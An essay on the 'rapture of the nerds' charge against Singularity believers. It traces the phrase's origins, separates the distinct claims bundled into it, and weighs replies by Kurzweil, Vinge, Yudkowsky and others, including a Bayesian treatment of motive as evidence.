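# How Singularity Advocates Answered the "Rapture of the Nerds" Charge

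## What the charge says and whom it was aimed at

"The rapture of the nerds" is a mocking name for belief in the technological Singularity, a predicted time when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Critics who use the phrase mean that the belief is a religious hope expressed in technical terms. Advocates of the Singularity have given conflicting answers. Some produced charts to show that the forecast had nothing to do with religion, while others said they were happy with the religious description.

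### The Singularity and the Rapture

People use the word "Singularity" for three different things, often without noticing the switch. The oldest is accelerating change, which doesn't require a thinking machine. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation with John von Neumann about technology speeding up until human history seemed to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which life as people knew it could not continue. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, an early guide to the movement, gives the popular version, in which language took millions of years to develop, the printing press a few millennia more, digital computers a few centuries and the Internet a couple of decades, so at some point progress will take no time at all.

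In the second sense, the Singularity is a horizon, defined by ignorance of what lies beyond it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in a paper for a NASA symposium. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes a point at which people must discard their old models, and says that science fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". The word comes from physics, where no information escapes from a black hole to an outside observer.

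The third sense is an intelligence explosion, a chain of AI systems each designing a better successor and ending far above human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, he reasoned, so a machine that beat humans at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. Worley has a toy version. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it and starts again, and each round takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds two years however many rounds there are. Hence the mathematical flavor of the name: on these assumptions speed runs off to infinity at a finite date. (The assumptions are generous. Each doubling has to be as easy as the last, and physics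 must never get in the way.)

Vinge combined the three senses. He expected steadily improving hardware to produce an intelligence greater than human, expected that intelligence to grow at a runaway pace, and thought nobody could see past the result. But the senses conflict once anyone asks what the Singularity will be like, because if the horizon is real, nobody can know that paradise lies behind it. Worley concedes that no one is really sure, then promises general enlightenment, an end to pain and suffering, and lives as long as people want, something close to Utopia and perhaps "Apotheosis". The critics were reacting far more to this kind of writing than to Good's syllogism.

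Some Christians believe in the Rapture, an event at the end of the age in which God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The idea was familiar enough in America to appear on bumper stickers. *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999) cites a 1980s poll in which 39 percent of Americans agreed with the preachers Jerry Falwell and Pat Robertson that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow.

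### Where the phrase came from

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. Shalizi (1999) put the phrase in the title of his review of the novel, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, and used it as a plain synonym for the Singularity.

MacLeod has denied coining the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with readers, his friend and fellow novelist Charles Stross also said that MacLeod had picked it up somewhere, though Stross could not remember where. One plausible source is the Extropians, the group the joke was about. They were techno-optimists, mostly libertarian, who argued on a mailing list through the 1990s about outgrowing the human body. Williams reports that by June 1999 they were joking about "the technorapture".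 MacLeod seems to have known something of their arguments. In the exchange *An old skeleton tumbles out of the list closet*, which includes Stross (2012), list members were embarrassed to recognize one of their old threads in an essay on socialism and transhumanism that MacLeod published in 2012.

The phrase may have originated among the Extropians, but this probably can't be checked. Their list began as a private one for paying members, and nobody archived its early years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was appalled when another member told him this. The Extropians certainly knew the novel, since Van Sickle (2000), in *Re: MacLeod's Cassini Division*, was quoting passages from it to the list by October 2000.

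The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow developed the comparison much more fully in 2005, when he interviewed Ray Kurzweil for *Asimov's*. Kurzweil, an inventor who had built companies in text recognition, speech synthesis and electronic music, was about to publish *The Singularity Is Near*. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, Doctorow begins by saying he cannot tell whether the Singularity is a technical belief system or a spiritual one. He then retells it as a promise to the righteous that if they keep themselves pure and live in a just society, they will survive until "a moment of Rapture" when the flesh falls away and consciousness ascends. Near the end he adds more resemblances: rules for the virtuous care of the body, worry about unbelievers who get in the way, and an account of what it means to be human.

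Doctorow also raised an objection unrelated to religion in the same article, though the slogan is what lasted. He read Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as claiming that cheap computing and a detailed brain scan would be enough to produce a working mind, with evolutionary algorithms solving the hard part. Such an algorithm generates thousands of random programs, keeps the ones that do best at some task, and breeds the next generation from them. Doctorow pointed out that this works only if the machine can score the candidates, and nobody knows how to score a trillion brain models for how closely each resembles a conscious mind, let alone a particular person's. Kurzweil admitted to "a sleight of hand" in the old book. He said that in the new one he would explain how to reverse-engineer the brain region by region, and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen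 of its several hundred regions. He also told Doctorow that the Singularity would be "gradual, smooth", a great leap made of many small steps.

Doctorow had written Singularity stories himself, some of them with Stross, whom he calls the "mad antipope of the Singularity". Stross's own complaint was at first literary. In an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog, Stross credits MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture of the nerds" and complains that other writers had turned Vinge's idea into "magic pixie dust" that could do anything. That is a fair criticism of lazy novels, but it is not a serious objection to forecasts.

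Others used the phrase against the forecasters. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* objected to the science press's respectful coverage of Singularity stories and identified Kurzweil as chief spokesman for the "life-everlasting version". The science journalist John Horgan wrote against the idea in 2008, debated Kurzweil at that year's Singularity Summit, and returned to the subject in 2010 with Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, which used the phrase "rapture of the geeks". He put his doubts to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2016 exchange. In September 2012, Doctorow and Stross published *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel about a technophobe on a jury that decides which inventions to release. Doctorow told readers that the book expressed "measured ambivalence", and Stross said it would be "kind of cool" if everyone did upload to an AI heaven tomorrow.

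The charge of religious belief has since widened to include people who predict extinction as well as those who promise heaven. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Farrell applies the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" to Kurzweil's book and then describes two warring cults: those who fear godlike AI, Yudkowsky prominent among them, and the "effective accelerationists" who want it sooner.

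### Who the singularitarians were

Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" but did little with it. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, then decided to build a movement and asked Plus for ownership of the word. In his account, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, he defines it "to involve activism". Worley likewise defines a singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", so a person may expect the Singularity without being one. The movement gathered around Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and aimed to bring the event about quickly and safely. The concern for safety was serious, and Worley rates the chance of disaster as high if anyone were to build the necessary AI at the time of writing.

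Kurzweil's definition is much looser. In "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he applies the word to someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on it, without requiring them to do anything about it. Other writers loosened the word further, to cover anyone who predicts a Singularity at all, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "elder Singularitarians". The broad sense is the useful one for following the dispute, since the critics rarely drew the distinction. In that sense, a singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity, while the stricter early use also required working to bring it about safely.

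Vinge does not fit the strict definition well. He recommended research on joining people and computers as an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. But he also thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result, and wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

Singularity advocates also gathered on mailing lists, and Worley refers readers with more questions to two of them, the Extropians' list and SL4. The forum post *a double feature on the extropians* lists Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent Extropians. They disagreed about what was coming and how much of it to welcome, so "the nerds" did not share a single creed. Most critics between 2005 and 2010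 were writing about Kurzweil. An answer that works for him may be useless to Yudkowsky, and vice versa.

### Five claims in one phrase

The joke is short, and at least five different accusations fit inside it.

The likeness claim is that belief in the Singularity has the same content and structure as belief in the Rapture. It is the only one of the five claims stated in the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" itself. Doctorow's picture of the flesh sloughing away is still the most vivid statement of the claim.

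The motive claim is that people believe in the Singularity because they fear death or want salvation. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, hinted at this in a *New York Times* article that a reader quoted to Doctorow and colleagues. He said that people who predict a very utopian future always predict that it will come before they die. His remark is strictly about dates, and inferring a motive from it is risky. Vinge, for example, gave a date within thirty years but wished it were further off. Williams made a version of the claim without the fear of death, saying that for many people the idea maps onto a "human hardwiring for religion".

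The faith claim is that the belief goes beyond what evidence or argument supports. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier made an early version of it in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), which attacks the "resplendent dogma" of people he calls cybernetic totalists. Horgan made the point more sharply in Scientific American. A newspaper had implied that the Singularity deserved respect because accomplished people believed in it, and he replied that he also knew smart Catholics and Buddhists, whose faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. Horgan also raised an ordinary scientific objection that does not depend on the comparison with religion. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design must be manageable because the compressed genome holds only about 50 million bytes, and Horgan answered that a decade or two of research in neuroscience and genetics had revealed deeper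 and deeper complexity.

The failed-prophecy claim is that predictions of a transformed world have always failed, so this one probably will too. Vinge met a narrow form of it before the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" was in print. His 1993 paper reports that the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same kind of claim for thirty years. Vinge responds by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Platt had some grounds for his criticism, since Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. But Platt was counting failed forecasts about AI, while later critics would count failed prophecies about the end of the world, and the two records may support different conclusions.

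The last claim, the conduct claim, is that believers behave like a religious group by waiting passively, devoting themselves to leaders or evangelizing. Horgan also makes this claim, calling the movement a "cult" and the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he attended, "a revival meeting for the faithful".

None of these claims entails another, or entails that the Singularity will not happen. A belief can resemble a religious doctrine and still be true. Cosmologists accept the big bang theory, though it gives the universe a beginning and one of the first people to propose it, Georges Lemaître, was a Catholic priest. People can also be right about something they want to be true. Good's forecast, by contrast, rested on an argument and included no promise of eternal life, but its date was wrong. The faith claim concerns only how well the belief is supported, and a badly supported guess sometimes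 turns out to be right. The failed-prophecy claim comes closest to a denial of the forecast, but it is only that the forecast is probably false.

Critics can, however, legitimately connect these claims. Likeness alone proves little, but if Singularity belief really is the same kind of thing as millenarian prophecy, the dismal record of such prophecy is evidence against it. A wish to live forever cannot show that a forecast is wrong, but it gives outsiders some reason to discount the believers' testimony even before anyone has shown that the forecast is poorly supported. Once someone has shown that, the wish can explain why clever people hold the forecast anyway. The charge therefore depends mostly on the faith claim. If that claim fails, the other four describe the believers but provide little evidence about the future.

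All this suggests a simple test for any reply: which of the claims does it answer, and what does it leave standing?

| Claim | What a reply would have to show | What could still be true afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | The two beliefs differ in content or structure | The forecast has no good support |
| Motive | Believers hold it for reasons other than fear of death or a wish for salvation | Their reasons are bad ones |
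| Faith | Evidence or argument supports the belief as strongly as people hold it | Believers also want it to be true, and act like a sect |
| Failed prophecy | The forecast belongs with a different set of past cases, or the record is better than critics think | This particular forecast is wrong |
| Conduct | Believers do not wait passively, revere leaders or evangelize | The belief itself has the shape of a religious one |

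Kurzweil told Doctorow that the Singularity would be gradual. That would make it less like the Rapture, which is sudden. But his remark does not address the promise of immortality, which was the larger part of Doctorow's comparison. It also gives no reason to think that a gradual Singularity will happen.

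## Replies that called it a quip or denied the likeness

Kurzweil at least gave Doctorow a reason for thinking the Singularity different from the Rapture. Other advocates treated the phrase as a joke or an insult, or denied the likeness with little explanation.

The phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" is a joke and needs no rebuttal, but people who use it often make other claims alongside it. In the MetaFilter discussion *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), one participant quoted the comics writer Warren Ellis, who thought people had denigrated the Singularity as "The Rapture For Nerds" and "not without cause". Another objected to the word "denigrated", believing that the phrase was MacLeod's and had enough irony in it to be "not straightforwardly negative". That may be right about MacLeod, but it doesn't answer Ellis, who also compared Vinge to L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded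 Scientology, and said there was no evidence that the Singularity would ever exist. The Hubbard comparison needs no answer, but the remark about evidence is the charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith, and an advocate who dismisses the whole passage as a quip hasn't answered that charge.

Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, flatly denied the likeness in the title of a post, "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". Kurzweil denied it by email in 2011. That October, a pseudonymous campaigner who organized monthly messages to the public about the Singularity wrote a much longer and angrier denial.

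### "The opposite of religion"

*Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) responds to an article about the novelist William Gibson and his "Geek Rapture", and calls the comparison a smear. It argues that religious people have faith that supernatural powers will work miracles, while people who expect the Singularity have confidence in human skill. It therefore calls the Singularity "the opposite of religion" and says that anyone who must file it under a philosophy should choose atheism.

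Singularity Utopia then argues that critics wrongly equate the Singularity with paradise because both would be vast improvements, and compares this to concluding that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. Singularity Utopia's second example, which is better, is that heart transplants transform people's lives, yet nobody calls them miracles performed by God.

The cheetah analogy shows that two things can share a property without being the same thing, so a critic who reasons from "both promise a better world" to "both are religions" has made a mistake. But a shared property can still matter, depending on what someone wants to know. A car's speed matters to a person deciding whether to step into the road, even though the car isn't a cheetah. Similarly, a critic can argue that if hopes of paradise tend to make people careless about evidence, a hope of paradise through engineering may do so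 too. The analogy can't rule this out, because it only addresses whether the two are the same thing.

The heart transplant comparison has a different problem. Surgeons had performed thousands of transplants by 2011, and anyone could count the survivors, while the Singularity was still a forecast. Singularity Utopia writes that the Singularity "is science and technology", which assumes the forecast will come true.

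The rest of the article makes the comparison easier to draw. Its author looks forward to a time when people can live forever, travel to any planet and make any product at home for free, and grants that this technological utopia "may be heavenly but it is not heaven". The author supposes that science fiction writers resist the idea because reality is about to outdo their stories, but offers no more evidence for this claim about the critics' motives than the critics offer for theirs about the advocates'.

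### Smith's list

Critics had already claimed several resemblances between the Singularity and the Rapture. The radio preacher Harold Camping had announced that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011, with a massive earthquake, and that the world would end in October after five months of catastrophes. Many people laughed at the prediction. The day before the earthquake was due, Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who writes on bioethics, published *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common* in First Things, telling transhumanists that they were in no position to laugh at it. In a longer version, he listed eight resemblances and complained that *Time* and the *New York Times* were covering the Singularity respectfully in the same weeks.

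| Smith's point: both... | What singularitarian texts contain | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| happen at a specific moment | Kurzweil names 2045; Vinge thought a slow change over years was plausible | For Kurzweil |
| rest on faith, the "evidence of things not seen" | Nobody has seen a superhuman machine | For any forecast of something new |
| come with a creed, which in one case is "materialistic scientism" | Singularity Utopia claims to rely wholly on logic | Assumes the point in dispute |
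| offer hope that death will be defeated | Kurzweil and Singularity Utopia both do | For them, fully |
| begin a new age | Every version does | True, but also true of the steam engine |
| bring peace and an end to suffering | Worley promises an end to pain and suffering | For the utopians |
| restore Eden, where the lion lies down with the lamb | Some transhumanists want to "uplift" animals into moral agency | For a few people |
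| give people immortal, "glorified" bodies | Smith cites a biologist who predicted pure mental beings | Poorly, since a pure mind has no body |

About half the points on the list are sound. The defeat of death and the end of suffering are central to the Christian hope, and some advocates explicitly promised both. A flat denial of any likeness is therefore false for Worley's FAQ and for Singularity Utopia's own article.

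Vinge's view is much harder to fit to the Rapture comparison. In a message that Robin Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' list in September 1998, Vinge said he had reduced his thesis to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that the progress following it is obscure. He said the shape of the world afterward was "not at all specified or restricted". Someone who believes only this doesn't promise peace, immortality, Eden or new bodies, so four of Smith's eight points don't apply. Prophets of the Rapture usually claim to know much more about what will follow, but Vinge said in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

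In a *Lightspeed* interview, Vernor Vinge said that post-Singularity technology could easily give people a lifespan of a thousand years, and that humanity could now talk "with some realism" about getting what it had always wanted. But he thought living forever would be strange, because a human mind can absorb only so much variety. After 100,000 years, a person might be little more than a repeating tape loop. Avoiding that would mean growing into something greater, until the present self was as small a part of the result as a fertilized egg is of an adult. Vinge's immortals might therefore not count as the same people, whereas in the Christian story the person who believed is the same person who wakes up in heaven. This is a real difference on the point where Smith's list is strongest.

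Kurzweil conceded more about the horizon in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), where he said that seeing past a black hole's horizon is difficult but not impossible, since some radiation gets out. That is a reasonable summary of the physics. It also lets advocates describe what lies beyond the Singularity, and Kurzweil's descriptions are full of what Smith pointed to.

### Four differences

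Advocates who argue against the comparison instead of just protesting it tend to cite four differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. The Singularity involves no supernatural agent, it doesn't reserve its benefits for believers, it could turn out badly, and people have to build it.

Smith would have agreed that the Singularity involves no supernatural agent. He called it "merely a materialist version of the Rapture", so Singularity Utopia's insistence that it is atheist only repeats half of his description. Singularity Utopia even expects science to "supersede" God's powers, which a reader could fairly take to mean that the Singularity will do what God was supposed to do, and do it better. Still, the absence of God matters. Most people who dismiss the Rapture do so because they don't believe that anyone exists who could carry it out. That objection doesn't apply to the Singularity,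 which would need only engineers. Some of the ridicule people feel for the Rapture therefore rests on atheism, and a critic who directs it at the Singularity has to find other grounds for that part.

The advocates are right to deny that their idea promises salvation only to believers. Lanier said that people get an afterlife out of the idea because they will be "on the inside track when the singularity happens". Yudkowsky attributed the charge to "pattern completion", in which critics see several features of a religion and their minds fill in the rest, including a doctrine that only those who believe in the Singularity will be saved. In the same online discussion, one participant recalled meeting only one person with a similar view, who thought that only those who had helped develop the technology would *deserve* to benefit. Another pointed out that people can free-ride on efforts to prevent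 a disaster. If somebody deflects an asteroid, people who never thought about asteroids survive too.

Lanier's point holds in a weak, practical sense. The *Time* story that Smith quoted describes Kurzweil's health regimen as an attempt to stay alive until machines can cure aging, and a person who expects the cure has more reason to try. But benefiting from the cure depends on being alive when it arrives, so a 30-year-old skeptic has much better prospects than an 80-year-old believer.

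Yudkowsky's correction answers Lanier and Doctorow's account of the Singularity as a promise to the pure and the just, but it doesn't answer Smith, who left salvation by belief off his list.

The two beliefs differ more over who decides the outcome than over whether it could be bad. Vinge took the possibility of a bad outcome seriously, and in the abstract of his 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asked whether people could avoid the end of the human era or at least guide events so as to survive. Camping's followers also expected catastrophe, in the form of an earthquake and the end of the world. Religious stories about the last days are full of catastrophe, which is why Farrell could apply the phrase to people who fear AI as easily as to people who long for it. But Camping thought God had settled the outcome and the date, while Vinge thought that what people did beforehand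 might change the outcome.

Some advocates denied that the Singularity could turn out badly. An article on Singularity Weblog, the site that published Singularity Utopia, calls it "utterly illogical" to expect AI to be dangerous in any way and says that the only threat to humanity's existence is the fear of AI. Advocates who believe this can't cite the risk of disaster as a difference between the Singularity and heaven.

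The remaining difference is that people have to build an AI, whereas the Rapture requires no human work. But advocates have also described the Singularity as certain, which weakens this distinction. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps build the next. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he treats this law as proof that the Singularity is, in the critic's words, "not just likely but inevitable". Singularity Utopia also writes of the intelligence explosion "we are heading towards" as though it were inevitable. Vinge came close to the same view in Marshall's interview *time will tell*, where he said that if the technology is possible, "I don't think that any tyranny can stop it".

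The two positions are compatible. Vinge argued that each small improvement in computing is worth so much to artists, businesses and armies that somebody will always make the next one. People do the work, but no particular person is necessary. To someone reading about it at home, the Singularity could therefore feel a lot like the Rapture, an event that is coming whatever they do. Some people evidently took it that way. According to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010), Michael Anissimov, media director of the Singularity Institute, lost patience with transhumanists who expected technology to solve all their problems, and advised them to go for a run.

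Vinge was again less certain. He allowed that a nuclear war could stop progress, and in 2007 he gave a talk on what the future would look like if the Singularity never came. He told Lightspeed that anyone with an idea about the future ought to work out a plausible scenario in which it fails. Few people who expect the Rapture have planned for the possibility that it won't happen. This may be the most telling difference of all, though it reflects how Vinge thinks rather than the Singularity itself.

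### When dismissal is fair

Advocates are entitled to ignore the phrase "Rapture of the nerds" when no argument accompanies it, because there is nothing to refute. Their opponents have relied on the same principle. When Anissimov described an argument on a blog at The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, as "religious", the blog's writer called his post intellectually lazy. If that criticism was fair, it also applies to dismissing a singularitarian's views as "Rapture" without giving a reason.

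Often, however, the phrase stands for arguments that an advocate would miss by dismissing it as a quip. Stross used it at the start of his 2011 essay against the Singularity, part of which Hanson reprinted in *Stross on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias. Stross wrote that readers of his novels kept assuming he believed in "the rapture of the nerds", and that he wanted to correct them. He then told them that Santa Claus doesn't exist and gave three arguments.

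Kevin Kelly did the same in the essay that Kurzweil was answering in 2006. Veneer Magazine's text of the essay includes a description of the Rapture, with repaired bodies and a date "in the near future", which Kelly calls "almost identical to the techno-Rapture of the singularity". But he then gives reasons to think that superhuman AI would not guarantee immortality. A self may not be easy to move out of its body, people may not much like the engineered bodies on offer, and intelligence alone may not be enough to overcome death. These objections don't depend on the comparison with the Rapture. They also address the part of the forecast that most resembles religion, so calling the comparison nonsense evades them.

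The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues made the comparison seriously in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). They grouped the Singularity with Christian miracle claims as an event that is weighty, unseen and "temporally removed", and argued that its believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith without adequate support from reason or evidence. They added that this did not make the belief false. They also complained that they had searched the advocates' writings for an account of how superhuman machine intelligence would differ from human intelligence, and had found none. Speed alone would not be enough, they said, since a fast computer running a simple program is still running a simple program.

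Vinge's published reply is much better than a denial. He accepted all three adjectives: the Singularity is certainly weighty, nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the event is still in the future. He then answered the complaint with a target that was at least specific, a much faster version of a machine that passes Turing's test. A computer passes that test if people conversing with it can't tell it from a human. He had called this faster machine "weak superhumanity" in 1993, and had said "weak" because he expected much more. Bringsjord and colleagues had also objected that machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. Vinge replied that the test they proposed sounded feasible with the computers of 2012, and AI systems have long since surpassed such a novice.

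Anissimov replied in the same volume but did not address the religious comparison. He said that the substance of the critique was in one paragraph, about whether human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. He thought this was most likely human exceptionalism, an intuition that people have something special no machine could duplicate. He compared it to the old belief in an immaterial soul, and so attributed a remnant of religious thinking to his critics. Vinge was more relaxed about the comparison. He wrote that some of the people working toward the Singularity might be "somewhat fideistic", and that this was fine because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often and invent less.

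## The reply that critics commit the genetic fallacy

When Anissimov attributed his critics' doubts to a leftover belief in souls, he was explaining why they disagreed with him, not showing that they were wrong. Singularity advocates object when critics do the same to them. They say that fear of death or a religious upbringing may explain why somebody expects superhuman machines but has no bearing on whether anyone will build them.

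The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from or why people hold it. A chapter titled *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), in a handbook of bad arguments, limits it to conclusions that rest "solely on origin". The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but benzene does have that structure. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives another example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA. Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry made sure later governments knew this, but smoking causes cancer regardless of who first banned it.

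In 1941 C. S. Lewis described a close relative of the fallacy, which he called "Bulverism". A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and goes straight to explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never have to refute anybody again. Lewis argued that you should show that someone is wrong before explaining why. If a man says that he has a large balance at the bank and you suspect wishful thinking, you first check his sums. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, because they may then explain the error.

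Lewis was a Christian, and an advocate who borrows his defense has to let Christians use it too. The advocate must accept that the fear of death doesn't disprove the resurrection of the dead any more than it disproves the Singularity.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Horgan

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the reply in 2016. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan repeated his earlier description of the Singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and asked Yudkowsky why it was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. "This never works."

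Yudkowsky considered what would happen if somebody built an AI that could do the work humans do in making it smarter. Either each improvement would lead to a bigger one until the machine became superintelligent, or the gains would shrink and the process would peter out. The outcome would depend on facts about algorithms. Some people would be escapist in either case, so finding escapists among the believers tells an observer very little about which outcome to expect. Yudkowsky compared forecasting on such evidence to running a car without fuel.

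Yudkowsky's example was goblins in the closet. Many people think it is rational to disbelieve in them because the belief is childish, the sort of thing that stupid people hold. Yudkowsky said the rational thing to do is to open the closet and look, because what a person then believes will depend on whether there are goblins. Someone who judges the belief by the kind of people who hold it will disbelieve in goblins whether or not there are any, and will be wrong if there are.

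Nobody could test the claim directly in 2016, because nobody had built an AI that could improve itself in this way. Yudkowsky thought people could still look for indirect evidence by asking what else they would expect to see if machines had to stall at about the human level. For example, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once they had passed the best human players, and this had not happened. Someone may doubt how much chess proves, but that objection is about what machines can do, not about where the belief in a singularity came from.

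Horgan committed the fallacy if he meant "escapist," the motive claim in his question, as a reason to think that the Singularity won't happen. A complaint about psychoanalysis doesn't address "pseudoscientific," which is the faith claim. Horgan had also made scientific objections elsewhere, such as the one about the brain's complexity, so he wasn't basing his forecast on motives alone.

The remark about distraction concerns how people should spend their time and money, and Yudkowsky answered it separately. He granted that if no intelligence explosion occurred, his institute's work would achieve nothing and would have used money that could have bought mosquito nets. But if one did occur, an AI might kill, as adults, the children people had saved from malaria. He thought the second case more likely. This answers the objection on its merits, though it will persuade only people who already share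 his estimate.

A critic who argues from motive has to identify the motive correctly, and escapism is also a poor description of Yudkowsky's. Horgan admits that their first interview, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. In 2016 Yudkowsky told him that good outcomes would take hard work and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times. Someone looking for comfort could easily find a more reassuring forecast. Yudkowsky also said that he didn't want to be a cyborg. He wanted a very long life, because he wanted to live one more day and expected to want the same the next day, but he thought that literal immortality would require physicists to be wrong about the universe.

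### Kurzweil disputes the motive

Kurzweil had taken a different line in 2005, disputing a critic's account of his motives rather than their relevance. The technology writer George Gilder had described his views as "a substitute vision" for people who had lost their traditional faith. In the seventh chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil granted that there were at least apparent similarities between expecting the Singularity and expecting the transformations that religions describe. But he wrote that he had started studying technology trends to time his inventions, because an inventor has to guess what components will cost and what they will do when the product is ready. The models then grew beyond that purpose, he wrote, and he considered what they implied for society and for his own life only afterward.

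If this is true, it answers the motive claim for one man, but it may be incomplete. *Machines of Loving Grace*, citing Kurzweil himself, traces his interest in what future technology might make possible to the loss of his father, and describes him as certain that his father will be back soon. The two accounts are compatible, since a man can plot the price of computing to help his business and also hope to see his father again, but a reader who knows the second will probably find the first a little too simple.

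I would not call Kurzweil's reply a mistake, exactly, but it gives something away.

Kurzweil answers Gilder on Gilder's terms, which lets readers suppose that the forecast would be weaker if Kurzweil's motives had been religious. Yudkowsky's reply avoids this problem, because the price of computing does not depend on what Kurzweil hoped for when he plotted it.

Smith repeated Gilder's diagnosis in *The Materialists' Rapture*, published in First Things, writing that transhumanism offers a materialistic replacement for lost religious belief. He added a less flattering motive, a yearning to be extraordinary without the effort, such as having an engineer install musical talent instead of practicing an instrument for years. But Smith was asking why transhumanism was getting so much attention. Answering that question commits no fallacy, because it is reasonable to ask why any idea is popular, whether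 or not the idea is true.

### How much a motive is worth

"This never works" is too strong. Later in the same answer, Yudkowsky said only that escapism "isn't strong evidence", which leaves open how strong it is. Bayes's theorem gives a way to work that out. A person multiplies their starting odds on a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

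Suppose a reader gives the Singularity a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that believers find the idea comforting. People would like the thought of not dying whether or not machines were going to save them, so the chance of finding comforted believers might be 0.9 if the Singularity is coming and 0.8 if it isn't. Multiplying her odds by the ratio of these numbers, 1.125, raises her probability to about 11 percent. If the two numbers were swapped, it would fall to about 9 percent. The figures are invented, but any two whose ratio is close to 1 would barely change her estimate.

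The result changes if she can't follow the technical arguments and relies on experts. If an expert who goes by the evidence would endorse the forecast half the time when it is true and one time in ten when it is false, an endorsement is five times as likely if the forecast is true. One endorsement then raises her probability for the forecast from 10 percent to about 36 percent. But suppose she learns that two-thirds of the experts want the Singularity so badly that they would endorse the forecast whatever the evidence. The chance of an endorsement is now 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.5), or 0.83, if the forecast is true, and 2/3 + (1/3 × 0.1), or 0.70, if it is false. The ratio drops from 5 to about 1.2, and the endorsement raises her probability only to about 12 percent.

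| Evidence | Chance of it if the forecast is true | Chance of it if the forecast is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers find the idea comforting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| An expert who goes by the evidence endorses it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% |
| An expert endorses it, but two-thirds would do so regardless | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 12% |

Wishful thinking has removed nearly all the support that the expert's word had added, and the reader commits no fallacy by taking it into account. But it has not pushed the probability below 10 percent. Klement (2002) explains why in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* Wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, like consulting a magic eight-ball, but only an "anti-reliable" method, one that usually gives the wrong answer, would be evidence that the belief is false. A critic who says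 that hopes of this kind almost always fail is claiming to have found such a method, and needs the record of past predictions to prove it.

Klement also identifies one kind of argument that critics can answer by explaining a belief's origins, without committing a fallacy. People sometimes argue that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. A critic can then offer a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. Extra information often undermines an inference. Klement notes that a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, but not if he is also wearing a ski mask and brandishing a pistol.

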